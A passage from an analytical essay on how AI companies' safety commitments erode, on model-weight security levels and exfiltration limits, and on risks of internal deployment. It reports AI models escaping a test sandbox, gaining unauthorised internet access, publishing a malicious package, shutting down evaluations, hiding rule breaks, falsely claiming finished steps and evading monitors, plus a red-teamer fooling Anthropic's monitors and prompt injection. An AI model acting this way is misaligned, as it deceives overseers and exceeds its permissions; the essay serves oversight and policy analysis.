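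The argument about competitors works only if they would keep going and would be less careful than the company that paused. It also requires that the company do more good by staying at the frontier than harm by adding to the race, and the company is not a neutral judge of that. The argument is stronger against a long pause than a short one, because a short pause would give up little of the company's lead. Anthropic itself wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

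Companies can also make this argument's premise true by all acting on it. In its *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, called this a vicious cycle. Looser commitments speed up AI development, which gives companies a reason to loosen their commitments further.

In November 2026 the Center went further and organised a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It came out on the 18th, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the company's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker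 and the physicist Max Tegmark. The Center had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November (*AISN #86*, 2026).

The signatories range from safety researchers to people who want AI development to speed up, so they probably had different reasons for signing. Their number is evidence that Anthropic has lost trust, but it doesn't establish that Anthropic is more dangerous than its competitors, some of which never promised to halt. But a promise to pause matters mainly when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before that situation could arise.

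People also disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders think it did, and that many now expect it to make some effort on safety, but not enough to interfere much with its business plans. Anthropic had always described the policy as open to revision, and its board had the power to change it. But outsiders have little reason to rely on a commitment that a company can cancel whenever it becomes inconvenient.

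Laws could make such promises more reliable. METR cites California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. But such a law also gives companies a reason to promise less in their frameworks.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that Anthropic has always fallen short on safety because it concentrated on future catastrophes and neglected the harm its products could do now. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI, blamed competition. Fortune (2026) reports his view that both companies care more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety. His account fits Rasmussen's theory well, though it is one researcher's opinion.

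### Exceptions that become normal

An example from Anthropic closely follows Vaughan's sequence. In October 2024 the company reviewed the first year of its policy and listed the requirements it had missed. It had finished one round of tests three days after the deadline. Anthropic judged that the risk was minimal and that the extra days had improved the tests, and it extended the testing interval from three months to six.

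In another lapse, Anthropic had not designed its tests in one area to establish a safety buffer that the policy required, and it replaced that requirement with informal estimates. It had also left out some basic techniques for getting a model to show its full abilities, but in that case it kept the requirement and began tracking the omissions. Outsiders know about these lapses because Anthropic published them, so a company that reports none may just be less open.

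In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models that needed the level below. It explained that dangerous capabilities don't come in neat levels. This was a reasonable objection to the numbering, but the promise had also required the company to plan ahead.

Under an exception in OpenAI's rules, versions that OpenAI fine-tunes or distils from a model below the High threshold "ordinarily" need no further safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. Staff therefore have to suspect an increase before they order the tests that would measure it, even though post-training can now improve a model a great deal.

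Exceptions have also become normal in military work. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cites a report on companies that once broadly prohibited such work and now cooperate with armed forces. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was over the two uses the company still refused to allow.

Other exceptions may have happened only once. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, his commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 report, Mowshowitz lists an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. One such lapse is concerning, but it is not evidence that the company had come to accept unmonitored agents as normal.

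### Telling erosion from learning

Two questions help distinguish a company lowering its standards from one correcting a bad rule. Did the company specify beforehand what evidence would justify relaxing the rule? Could that evidence have led to a stricter rule instead?

The first question matters because people under pressure can justify almost any change afterwards. The second matters because a review that always reaches the same conclusion gives no information. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a rule is unnecessary. If reviewers relax 90% of unnecessary rules and 20% of necessary ones, and they relax this rule, the chance that it was unnecessary rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%. If they relax 90% of both kinds, the chance stays at 50%.

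| Change | Evidence specified beforehand? | Could it have led to a stricter rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic narrows its protection against insiders, May 2025 | No | In principle, if Anthropic had found insiders more dangerous than it expected |
| OpenAI adds its clause on competitors, April 2025 | Not for adding the clause, but the clause specifies evidence for later reductions | No, because a more careful competitor does not oblige OpenAI to do more |
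| Anthropic drops its promise to pause, February 2026 | Yes, but Anthropic did not report that the evidence had appeared | Yes, because uncertainty about a model had previously required stronger safeguards |

The change concerning insiders looks most like erosion. Anthropic justified this change with an argument about threats that it could have made when it wrote the rule, and it made the change in the same month that it first had to apply the standard. But a company may discover a rule's real flaws only when it prepares to apply it, so the timing is not conclusive evidence of erosion.

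OpenAI's clause does better on the first question because it limits the excuses the company can use later. The clause could also have committed OpenAI to improving its safeguards when a competitor's are better. Anthropic, for example, promises a "significant effort" to match a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at a similar cost.

Under version 2.2, Anthropic might lower its safeguards only if a competitor had passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. When it dropped its promise in February 2026, it instead cited the prospect of having to pause alone. Its uncertainty about the thresholds called for more caution under the old rules, which required it to treat a model as dangerous unless it could show otherwise. Dropping the promise was therefore mostly erosion by this test. Anthropic did learn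 that one company may be unable to meet the highest security standards, and a rule that nobody can follow is of little use. But it could have kept the promise for the levels it knew how to meet.

A change can fail this test and still be an improvement. Anthropic had not specified what would justify a longer interval between tests, but six months may well be better than three if the tests are more thorough. A company can also pass too easily by choosing conditions it expects to meet.

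The same questions apply when a company tightens its rules. OpenAI's framework already required extra safeguards during development for any model with Critical capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, reported that Astra was the first model to reach that level in cybersecurity and needed stronger safeguards. This was a case of learning, because OpenAI had specified the evidence beforehand and that evidence led to stricter precautions. Companies have also withheld models under their frameworks.

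However, OpenAI was less prepared than it had planned to be. In April 2025, it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company was still working on the new version two weeks before it rated Astra Critical.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July also pushed OpenAI to be more careful. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI cited the break-in and the early evidence about Astra as signs of growing risk. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models and by November was monitoring every internal use that involved tools. Constantin puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. Rasmussen's theory predicts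 that staff will look for ways to reduce that overhead, because they will notice it every day while the memory of the break-in fades.

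## What changes in security when a model leaves the laboratory

OpenAI can monitor its internal agents closely because its own employees run them on systems it controls. When a company lets outsiders use a model, it depends on people and computers it has less control over, and it usually has to make more copies of the weights. These changes affect the risks of theft, misuse and harmful action by the model differently.

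| What wider use adds | Theft of the weights | Misuse | Harmful action by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the weights in more data centres | Much easier, because a thief needs only the least protected copy | Little change unless a theft succeeds | Little change |
| More staff and contractors | Easier, if they work near the weights | Easier, if they can use versions without filters | Little change |
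| Customer accounts and keys | Little change, though customers can try to distil the model | Much easier, because anyone who steals a key can use the model | Little change |
| Untrusted input | Somewhat easier, because a request might exploit a flaw in the server's software | Easier, because users can try to get around safeguards | More likely, because hidden instructions can redirect an agent |
| Tools connected to customers' systems | Little change | More damaging, because whoever controls the account controls the tools | More damaging, because mistakes affect real systems |

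### The research cluster

RAND interviewed 32 experts for its 2024 report on model weights, which lists 38 methods that could help someone steal them. Many would work even if the model ran on a closed cluster and no outsider had ever used it. A thief could bribe an employee, get an accomplice hired, tamper with equipment before delivery or break into the building. RAND notes that a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

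Untrusted input also reaches the cluster because developers train models on huge amounts of outside data, some of which an attacker may have planted. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) propose in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that companies hold such data in a separate area until software and human reviewers have checked it, but they concede that even the best available checks are inadequate against a sophisticated attacker.

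### Employees and internal agents

Internal deployment mainly adds people and programs that work close to the weights. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people a company should authorise to access them. Some insisted that the weights can't be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. Companies can make a cut more practical by having most staff use the model through a narrow interface that returns answers but makes the weights hard to copy. That is enough for employees who want the model to write code, but researchers who retrain the model or study its internal workings need more direct access.

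*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from mid-2026, says that besides helpful-only models, companies run versions that researchers have trained to misbehave so that they can study the behaviour. Someone who stole a helpful-only model would have no refusals to remove, but this would save the thief little work. Jeffrey Ladish said in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024) that his research group had removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars.

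Internal agents also take in untrusted input when they read web pages or download software, even if no outsider can send them a request. These agents may be able to change the company's own code.

### Partners, testers and suppliers

In a limited release, the developer has to trust organisations whose security it can't fully inspect. Ladish gives the example of the F-35, an American fighter aircraft. Chinese hackers stole many of its designs by breaking into less secure companies on the project and using them to reach others.

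A developer that hosts the model itself avoids part of this problem because its partners never receive the weights. RAND cites leaks of two leading models, one from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024. In both cases, the developer had given copies to selected outsiders.

Partners who use a hosted model receive accounts and keys (codes that a program sends to show it is allowed to use the model). A stolen key doesn't give the thief the weights, and the developer can cancel the key. Until then, the thief can use whatever version of the model the key unlocks, and partners often get a version with fewer safeguards.

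The partners' results can be sensitive too. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview to find and repair 271 security flaws in its Firefox browser. A list of those flaws would have been very useful to an attacker before the repairs.

To measure what a model itself can do, outside testers often need a version without safeguards. They may run it in an environment that the developer did not build. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during such tests, after a misconfigured third-party environment let them reach the internet. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after the testers deliberately gave it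 internet access.

Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found four tests in which its models had reached the open internet. One partner had built all four tests, according to *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026). Partners must now meet requirements before they run Anthropic's models without safeguards.

Suppliers can give attackers a way in even if their work has nothing to do with the model. AI agents reportedly reached Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours (Abdullahi, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, October 2026).

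### Public release

Serving a model to the public takes a lot of hardware, often spread over many data centres, some owned by cloud providers. Every group of servers that answers requests needs a copy of the weights. RAND warns that a single copy with weaker security can defeat otherwise comprehensive protection. In October 2026 Anthropic (2026) added physical security at data centres to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of its goals, because it was building more data centres of its own.

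A public release can also remove some of the protection that a limited release seems to offer. Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, has filters that can block requests about hacking, biology and chemistry and pass them to an older model, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Reserving Mythos for selected partners limits who can use the model without those filters, but it does much less to prevent theft, because anyone who stole Fable's weights would also have the model behind Mythos.

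RAND points out that a public service has to be online almost all the time, which limits how far a company can isolate it. A company can disconnect a research cluster for a day to investigate suspicious activity, but if it disconnects a public service, customers notice within minutes.

The company also has to accept requests from people it has never vetted. Most attackers will try to make the model do something its safeguards are meant to prevent. A more ambitious attacker might write a request that exploits a flaw in the surrounding software to run their own code on the server, which would be a step towards stealing the weights.

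Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or an email and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. If customers have connected the agent to their files and payment system, the attacker may be able to use both without an account. Filters catch many of these attacks but not all, so Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* also recommends limiting what an agent can reach. For example, the company runs agents in virtual machines, which are simulated computers, and restricts their outgoing connections. It put more engineering effort into these boundaries than into any other defence, but many of its most surprising security failures still happened there.

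Even a good filter lets many dangerous requests through when a deployed model is heavily used. Suppose one request in 100,000 is dangerous and the filter blocks 99% of those. At 100,000 requests a day, one dangerous request gets through about every 100 days, but at a billion requests a day, 100 get through daily.

To find the people behind such requests, a company may need to keep records of what its customers write. Forrester reports that Anthropic retains all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days. This helps investigators but creates a large store of confidential conversations that someone could steal. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* that in September 2026 Anthropic introduced a system for business customers that automatically monitors for misuse without retaining their data.

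### RAND's five security levels

RAND rates the protection of weights by the kind of attacker it should withstand, on a scale from SL1 to SL5.

| Level | Attacks it should withstand | Typical attackers | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, or hackers who attack at random | Access controls and multifactor login |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attempts by professionals | Skilled individuals, or capable groups making a modest effort | Weights only on servers, never on employees' computers |
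| SL3 | Operations by crime syndicates and insiders | Criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | An interface that makes copying hard, and two independent layers of protection |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Intelligence agencies that can run more than 100 such operations a year | Hardware that limits outgoing data, and four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | The same agencies, when they make one target a priority | A completely isolated network, and eight layers |

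SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how badly the attacker wants the weights. Ladish suggests SL4 might be enough for a company ranked 400th on China's list of targets. A company with the first system of its kind would probably rank much higher. In planning for SL5, Thiergart and colleagues assume an opponent with several years, up to $1 billion and the equivalent of 1,000 experts.

RAND's experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but not about the highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The requirements for SL4 and SL5 are therefore informed guesses. The scale covers only the theft of weights, so a company could reach SL5 and still sell access to someone who misuses the model.

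Nobody has yet worked out how to serve the public at SL5. RAND exempts models in production use from its rule that weights stay on a completely isolated network, and calls for more research on how to protect those models. Thiergart and colleagues describe an isolated network for development, training and internal deployment. They expect that by the time a company needs such a network, its best models will be worth more for internal research than for sales.

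So a company that wants the strongest possible protection against theft has a reason to keep its model internal, but that reason is much weaker if its internal systems are also far below SL5.

### Where the leading companies stand

Companies do not publish ratings on RAND's scale, so outsiders have to estimate them. In February 2024 Ladish, who had worked on security at Anthropic until 2022, guessed that most leading companies were between SL2 and SL3. In the talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that the most advanced might be starting on some SL4 measures. By mid-2026 *Closing the AI Security Gap* rated them broadly at SL3. If these estimates are right, the companies advanced about half a level in more than two years.

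Anthropic aims for something close to SL3 under its ASL-3 standard. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the standard covers threats from criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use untargeted methods. Anthropic later excluded the employees best placed to steal the weights. It expects to need a higher standard against states that target it specifically.

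Anthropic has also adopted some stronger measures. Its May 2025 report on ASL-3 lists limits on outgoing data and a system that requires two people to authorise certain actions. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that Anthropic enforces the data limits in its network, whereas SL4 requires enforcement in hardware. An attacker who took control of the network equipment might so be able to lift them.

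The SL5 draft aims for companies to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. They would have to start preparing years earlier, because the plan calls for special buildings and chips. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much such networks would reduce productivity, though these lacked matching physical security. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

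A company can also become less secure without weakening its defences. In 2024, RAND judged which attack methods criminals could use and which only states could. If a criminal group can now use AI to find flaws that only intelligence agencies could find before, the same defences will stop fewer groups.

### How much a limit on outgoing data helps

RAND's experts argued heatedly about limiting how much data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. Some considered this extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive. Both sides can be right, because how well the limit works and how much it disrupts work depend on how heavily people use the model.

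The limit works because weights are large and answers are small. Suppose a model has 1 trillion parameters, which are the individual numbers in its weights, and each takes up one byte. The model is then 1 terabyte. A hundred researchers who each draw 1,000 replies a day, at 2 kilobytes per reply, produce

100 × 1,000 × 2 kilobytes = 200 megabytes a day.

At that rate, the outgoing data would take 5,000 days, or almost 14 years, to equal the size of the model. The company could set a cap of 400 megabytes a day, twice what the researchers normally need. A thief who secretly used all the spare capacity would still need 5,000 days, and by then the model would be obsolete.

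A public service that sends a billion replies a day, each about 2 kilobytes, sends out 2 terabytes of data daily, twice the size of the model. A daily cap of 400 megabytes would block more than 99.9% of this traffic. The company would have to set a far higher cap, and a thief could then send the model out without exceeding it.

| Use | Normal traffic per day | Cap per day | Time to move 1 terabyte through the spare capacity |
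|---|---|---|---|
| 100 researchers | 200 megabytes | 400 megabytes | 5,000 days |
| The same researchers with agents that draw 1,000 times as many replies | 200 gigabytes | 400 gigabytes | 5 days |
| Public service with a billion replies | 2 terabytes | 2.2 terabytes | 5 days |

As the middle row shows, heavy internal deployment can weaken the limit as much as a public release does.

A company could instead cap each server separately. If 10,000 servers shared the billion replies equally, each would send 200 megabytes a day, as much as the whole research team. With a cap of 400 megabytes per server, a thief who controlled one server would again need 5,000 days. But a thief who controlled 1,000 servers could take a different part of the model from each and finish in 5 days. A thief could plausibly control that many, because servers that run the same software usually have the same flaws.

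The company also has to move the weights itself whenever it supplies a new data centre. Under the SL5 draft, any transfer above the limit has to travel on encrypted physical media, such as disks. A company that updated its model every month at 20 sites would have to protect 240 deliveries a year.

No practical cap on data traffic would stop distillation or the loss of know-how. A thousand examples can be enough to train a capable student model. At 2 kilobytes each, they total 2 megabytes, or 1% of the research team's daily traffic. RAND notes that know-how can leak through a glimpse of a screen.

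### The unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The company offered it to only about 40 organisations because of the model's hacking ability. That day, a small group in a private online forum gained access to it through an Anthropic vendor's environment. One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor.

Bloomberg broke the story two weeks later. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account. The group had used the model regularly and still had access when Bloomberg published. Only one source, who was unnamed, said the group had not used the model for cyberattacks.

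Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond the vendor's environment, according to The Next Web (2026). *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre (Cal-CSIC), added that Anthropic had revoked the access and reported no other concerns about access control.

Anthropic's August Risk Report, summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same incident. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors, whose workers rate and annotate a model's answers, had used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. They had this access for several weeks, including about two weeks with Mythos Preview. The filters that block dangerous requests about biology were not running. The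 contractors did not obtain any weights or customer data, or break into the company's core networks.

The contractors could use Mythos Preview for two weeks. Anthropic did not notice the access itself but learned of it from an outside tip. It then contained the incident within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. It could end the incident completely only because the contractors had access to the model and not a copy of it.

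David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the 40 organisations probably had access. With that many people, a leak can be likely even if each person is unlikely to cause one. For example, if 2,000 people each have an independent 0.1% chance of leaking access, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999^2000, or about 86%.

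But these contractors worked for Anthropic's vendors, not for its chosen partners. They had unauthorised access to other Anthropic models before Mythos Preview became available to them, so they might have reached it even if Anthropic had never offered it to a partner. The incident is therefore weak evidence against limited release, and better evidence that a company should treat its vendors' workers as insiders.

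Lindner also concluded that if a random online group could gain access, China must have done so too. This was a guess, and the group had help from an insider, which a foreign agency might not have had.

Jeff Brown, a security expert quoted in IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), called the breach "almost disappointing in its ordinariness". RAND's SL3 requires a company's suppliers to be about as secure as the company itself, and the vendor involved evidently was not. The breach does not show that Anthropic stored the weights badly.

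### What wider deployment improves

A company builds stronger safeguards where it expects hostile users. The same Risk Report describes a case in which Anthropic protected its public service better than a channel it trusted. Anthropic introduced filters to block help with biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 they did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even unsophisticated attackers. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the logging.

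When Anthropic discovered the gap, it had a model search the transcripts. The model flagged 1,197 as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap very probably had not increased the risk in practice, but that similar gaps it didn't know about were now more likely.

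Wider deployment also brings in more testers. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes the company's bug bounty, which pays anyone who finds a serious way around its safeguards. Automation may reduce the need for outside testers. Anthropic compared its automated testing system with the best human entries on eight bounty questions and three generations of filters. The system did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

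But Anthropic had chosen those questions and already knew which filters it wanted to test. Outsiders can also find problems a company has missed, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable.

Public use also gives developers evidence about real attackers. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which people misused its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic stopped the misuse, used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, and shared information with the authorities and other companies where appropriate. The company found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos. Their stronger safeguards may explain this, but Fable had been on sale for less than three months, and some misuse may have escaped notice.

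Companies also learn from one another's incidents, which does not always require a public release. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Anthropic began reviewing its cybersecurity tests two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The review uncovered the three incidents in the misconfigured test environment. In one of them, a model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded.

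Public testing does much less to prevent the theft of weights, because users can try to get around a filter but can't inspect a data centre. For SL3, RAND recommends that companies hire an elite outside team, show it their designs and code, and have it try to break in. Companies can do this before they release anything.

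## How secure the laboratory is

Companies may guard a model less closely in the laboratory than after its release, because they expect most attacks to come from the public. Yet the laboratory's best model is usually more capable than anything the public can use, and it may be able to change the company's own code. Axios reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, considers the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face the most severe incident his company has seen. It happened during an internal test, and OpenAI never meant to release the main model involved.

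### Why companies use a model themselves first

A company that has just trained a model doesn't know exactly what it can do, and its employees are convenient testers. They know the model is unfinished, they can report odd behaviour to the people who trained it, and they put up with failures that would drive customers away. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, describe weeks or months of testing and adjustment inside the company before a possible release. Employees can also use the model straight away to help build its successor.

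Employees work with a new model when people have the least experience with it. Anthropic's staff, for example, used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. Many precautions came later because companies timed their main safety tests for the public release.

In January 2025, METR objected to testing AI models only just before release. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that a powerful AI could harm the public before anyone outside the company uses it, unlike cars and toys, which mainly endanger their users and so can sensibly be tested just before sale. A thief could copy the model's weights, an employee could secretly misuse it, or the model could sabotage research or copy itself to computers the company doesn't control. Scientists who study dangerous pathogens have to take strict precautions long before they have a product, and METR wanted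 the same from AI developers. At a minimum, it thought they should test a model for dangerous capabilities before using it widely themselves.

Withdrawing a model removes only some of these dangers. If a company cuts off its customers, they can no longer misuse the model, and if it stops using the model internally, the model can no longer damage its systems. But someone can still steal the weights for as long as the company keeps them.

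Foreign governments have a reason to sabotage internal AI systems as well as copy them, because these systems may be well ahead of public ones in hacking, biotechnology and AI research. Acharya and Delaney made this point in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They judged that the industry's security was probably not good enough to stop such attackers.

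In an April 2025 report from the evaluation group Apollo Research, Stix and colleagues worried more about how an internal system could affect AI research. A flawed model that helps to train and test the next one could pass on its flaws. And if internal systems sped up research enough, a company could gain a great deal of power before anyone outside noticed. Customers, journalists and independent researchers start testing a public model within hours of its release, but they can't test an internal model they don't know about.

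These arguments were mostly predictions when METR and Apollo Research published them. The events of 2026 provide evidence for some of them, especially the ones about models that act against their developers' wishes.

### Safeguards switched off for testing

In late September 2026, Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told reporters that models inside the laboratories "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that companies had not put internal safeguards in place. Chan called this a possible factor in recent incidents but did not name one (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). He also suspected that the test results companies publish don't reflect how they run their models.

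OpenAI and Anthropic have both admitted that safeguards were missing in particular tests. OpenAI deliberately left its safeguards off in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's models were running without the monitoring and filters used on their public versions when they gained access to other companies' systems from a misconfigured test environment.

A test of hacking ability needs a model that doesn't refuse, but monitoring can stay on because it records what the model does without stopping it from trying. A company that removes one kind of safeguard for a test could strengthen the others to compensate.

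These admissions are about tests, so they are weaker evidence about everyday work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, before the break-in, the company was already monitoring the written reasoning of a large majority of its internal coding agents. The monitors did not run on the evaluation. An agent handling an employee's routine request to fix a bug was therefore probably better supervised than the thousands of agents asked to break into software during the test.

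### Claude Mythos Preview inside Anthropic

Anthropic has published an unusually detailed account of deploying Mythos Preview internally. It had let employees use earlier models as soon as tests during training suggested that a version was ready. Mythos Preview looked so capable during training that the company first kept it out of its internal agent tools for 24 hours and let only a small group test it. The company wanted some assurance that the model would not damage its systems.

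Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes about a dozen quick assessments that company staff ran during those hours. They replayed a week of real coding requests from inside the company and checked whether the model was deliberately hiding its abilities. Security specialists tried to get it to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys, and it refused, even under pressure. The team found no sign that the model was consistently pursuing harmful goals, and recommended going ahead.

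The review found some warning signs. The model was better than its predecessor at completing a secret side task without alerting a monitor, and it sometimes claimed to have finished steps it had skipped. Research leaders considered the findings, and wider internal use began on 24 February 2026.

Worse behaviour appeared in the following weeks. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to escape from a secured computer and contact the researcher in charge. It did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. Another early version published internal technical material against an employee's wishes. When a researcher asked for one evaluation to be stopped, the model shut down similar evaluations for every user. In rare cases, early versions broke a rule and then tried to hide it.

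Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. The escape was less serious than it may sound, because the secured computer was separate from the systems that held the weights, and the model did not reach any internal service from it. Anthropic concluded that the models had been trying to complete their tasks by unacceptable means and had no hidden goal. But when the company began using the models, it did not know how large the risk was.

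#### Why the review missed the worst behaviour

The review included too few long sessions in which the model worked alone on a networked computer. Most of the trouble later occurred in such sessions, and Anthropic's automated tester struggled to imitate them convincingly. The model also did less varied work because only a small group had access to it, and the one-day deadline encouraged staff to look for blatant failures.

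Rarity was a problem too. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong in one long session out of 10,000. If reviewers run 1,000 such sessions, the chance that they see it at least once is

1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.095, or 9.5%.

Reviewers would need to run about 30,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in every 10,000. If the company then runs 100,000 sessions a day, that behaviour will occur about ten times a day. A longer review would help, but no practical review can match the amount of work a large company gives its agents.

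A company can also limit the damage a model could do in the first weeks, for example by giving it access only to copies of important systems and granting further permissions after a fixed number of monitored sessions. Anthropic plans to repeat the 24-hour review for future models, with trial runs beforehand and more tests in realistic conditions.

#### How good behaviour led to more risk

Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far, meaning that its behaviour came closest to what the company intended. But the company also thought the model probably posed a greater alignment-related risk than any it had released before. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, whose clients may be in more danger than a careless novice's because they hire the guide for harder climbs.

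Employees found that the model was reliable, so they used it for more work, often gave it wider permissions and checked on it less often. Suppose a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one, but does four times as much unsupervised work, and each failure can do three times as much damage. The expected damage is then

0.5 × 4 × 3 = 6 times as high.

The engineers Vaughan studied also treated each safe flight as a reason to accept the next one. Unlike NASA, Anthropic took the early incidents seriously. It changed the model's training several times in response and published an account that was unflattering to the company.

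By April, the company was using Mythos Preview for research, model training, security and the development of safeguards, in some cases with little human involvement. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) says that the model could not manage access controls, but had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions that the company was worried about. These included hiding flaws in code, skewing safety research and corrupting the training data of later models. Because limits on the model's permissions did not rule out any of these, Anthropic had to rely on the model behaving well and on its own ability to catch bad behaviour.

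The company rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, which it thought would be unacceptable with a more capable model. The company was judging its own product, but if it had only wanted to reassure people, it would have left out the errors.

The six weeks of internal use made the model safer for people outside Anthropic. The company's outside partners reported no serious incidents of this kind in small trials, and by the time of the announcement it had corrected the worst behaviour. If it had sold the first version in February, customers would have discovered these problems on their own computers. Internal use is a good way to find a model's faults, but during that time the model is working on systems that its successors and its safeguards depend on.

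### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's independent assessment of internal AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and confidential information about how the company used and monitored them.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether these agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without any human knowing or permitting it. The report concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust.

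According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could complete software projects that would take a human expert days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were noticeably worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent, skills they would need to stay hidden.

The evidence of a motive was mixed. When agents faced hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to look as if they had. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain lasting power. A model that cheats to finish its work might start extra agents to help, but it would have less reason to keep them running afterward.

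A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents. Playing the part of a hostile AI, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. However, a monitor that had also read the researcher's notes would have discovered the plan almost immediately. The best models of the time had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so METR thought it would be very hard for them to do the same. This protection will weaken if later models can plan such an attack without writing anything down.

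METR expected rogue deployments to become harder to shut down within months. Its finding is limited, since "plausibly" covers a wide range of probabilities and METR did not report that any agents had started such a deployment.

The assessment depended on the companies' cooperation. Any of them could have withdrawn without METR telling the public, so companies with worse results might have dropped out. Participating companies could also remove confidential details from the report. METR wanted to stay on good terms with them, avoided inviting comparisons, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly supported nor central to its conclusions. But the companies had no right to approve the final text, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements. These conditions make the report more likely to understate the risk than to exaggerate it.

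### The break-in at Hugging Face

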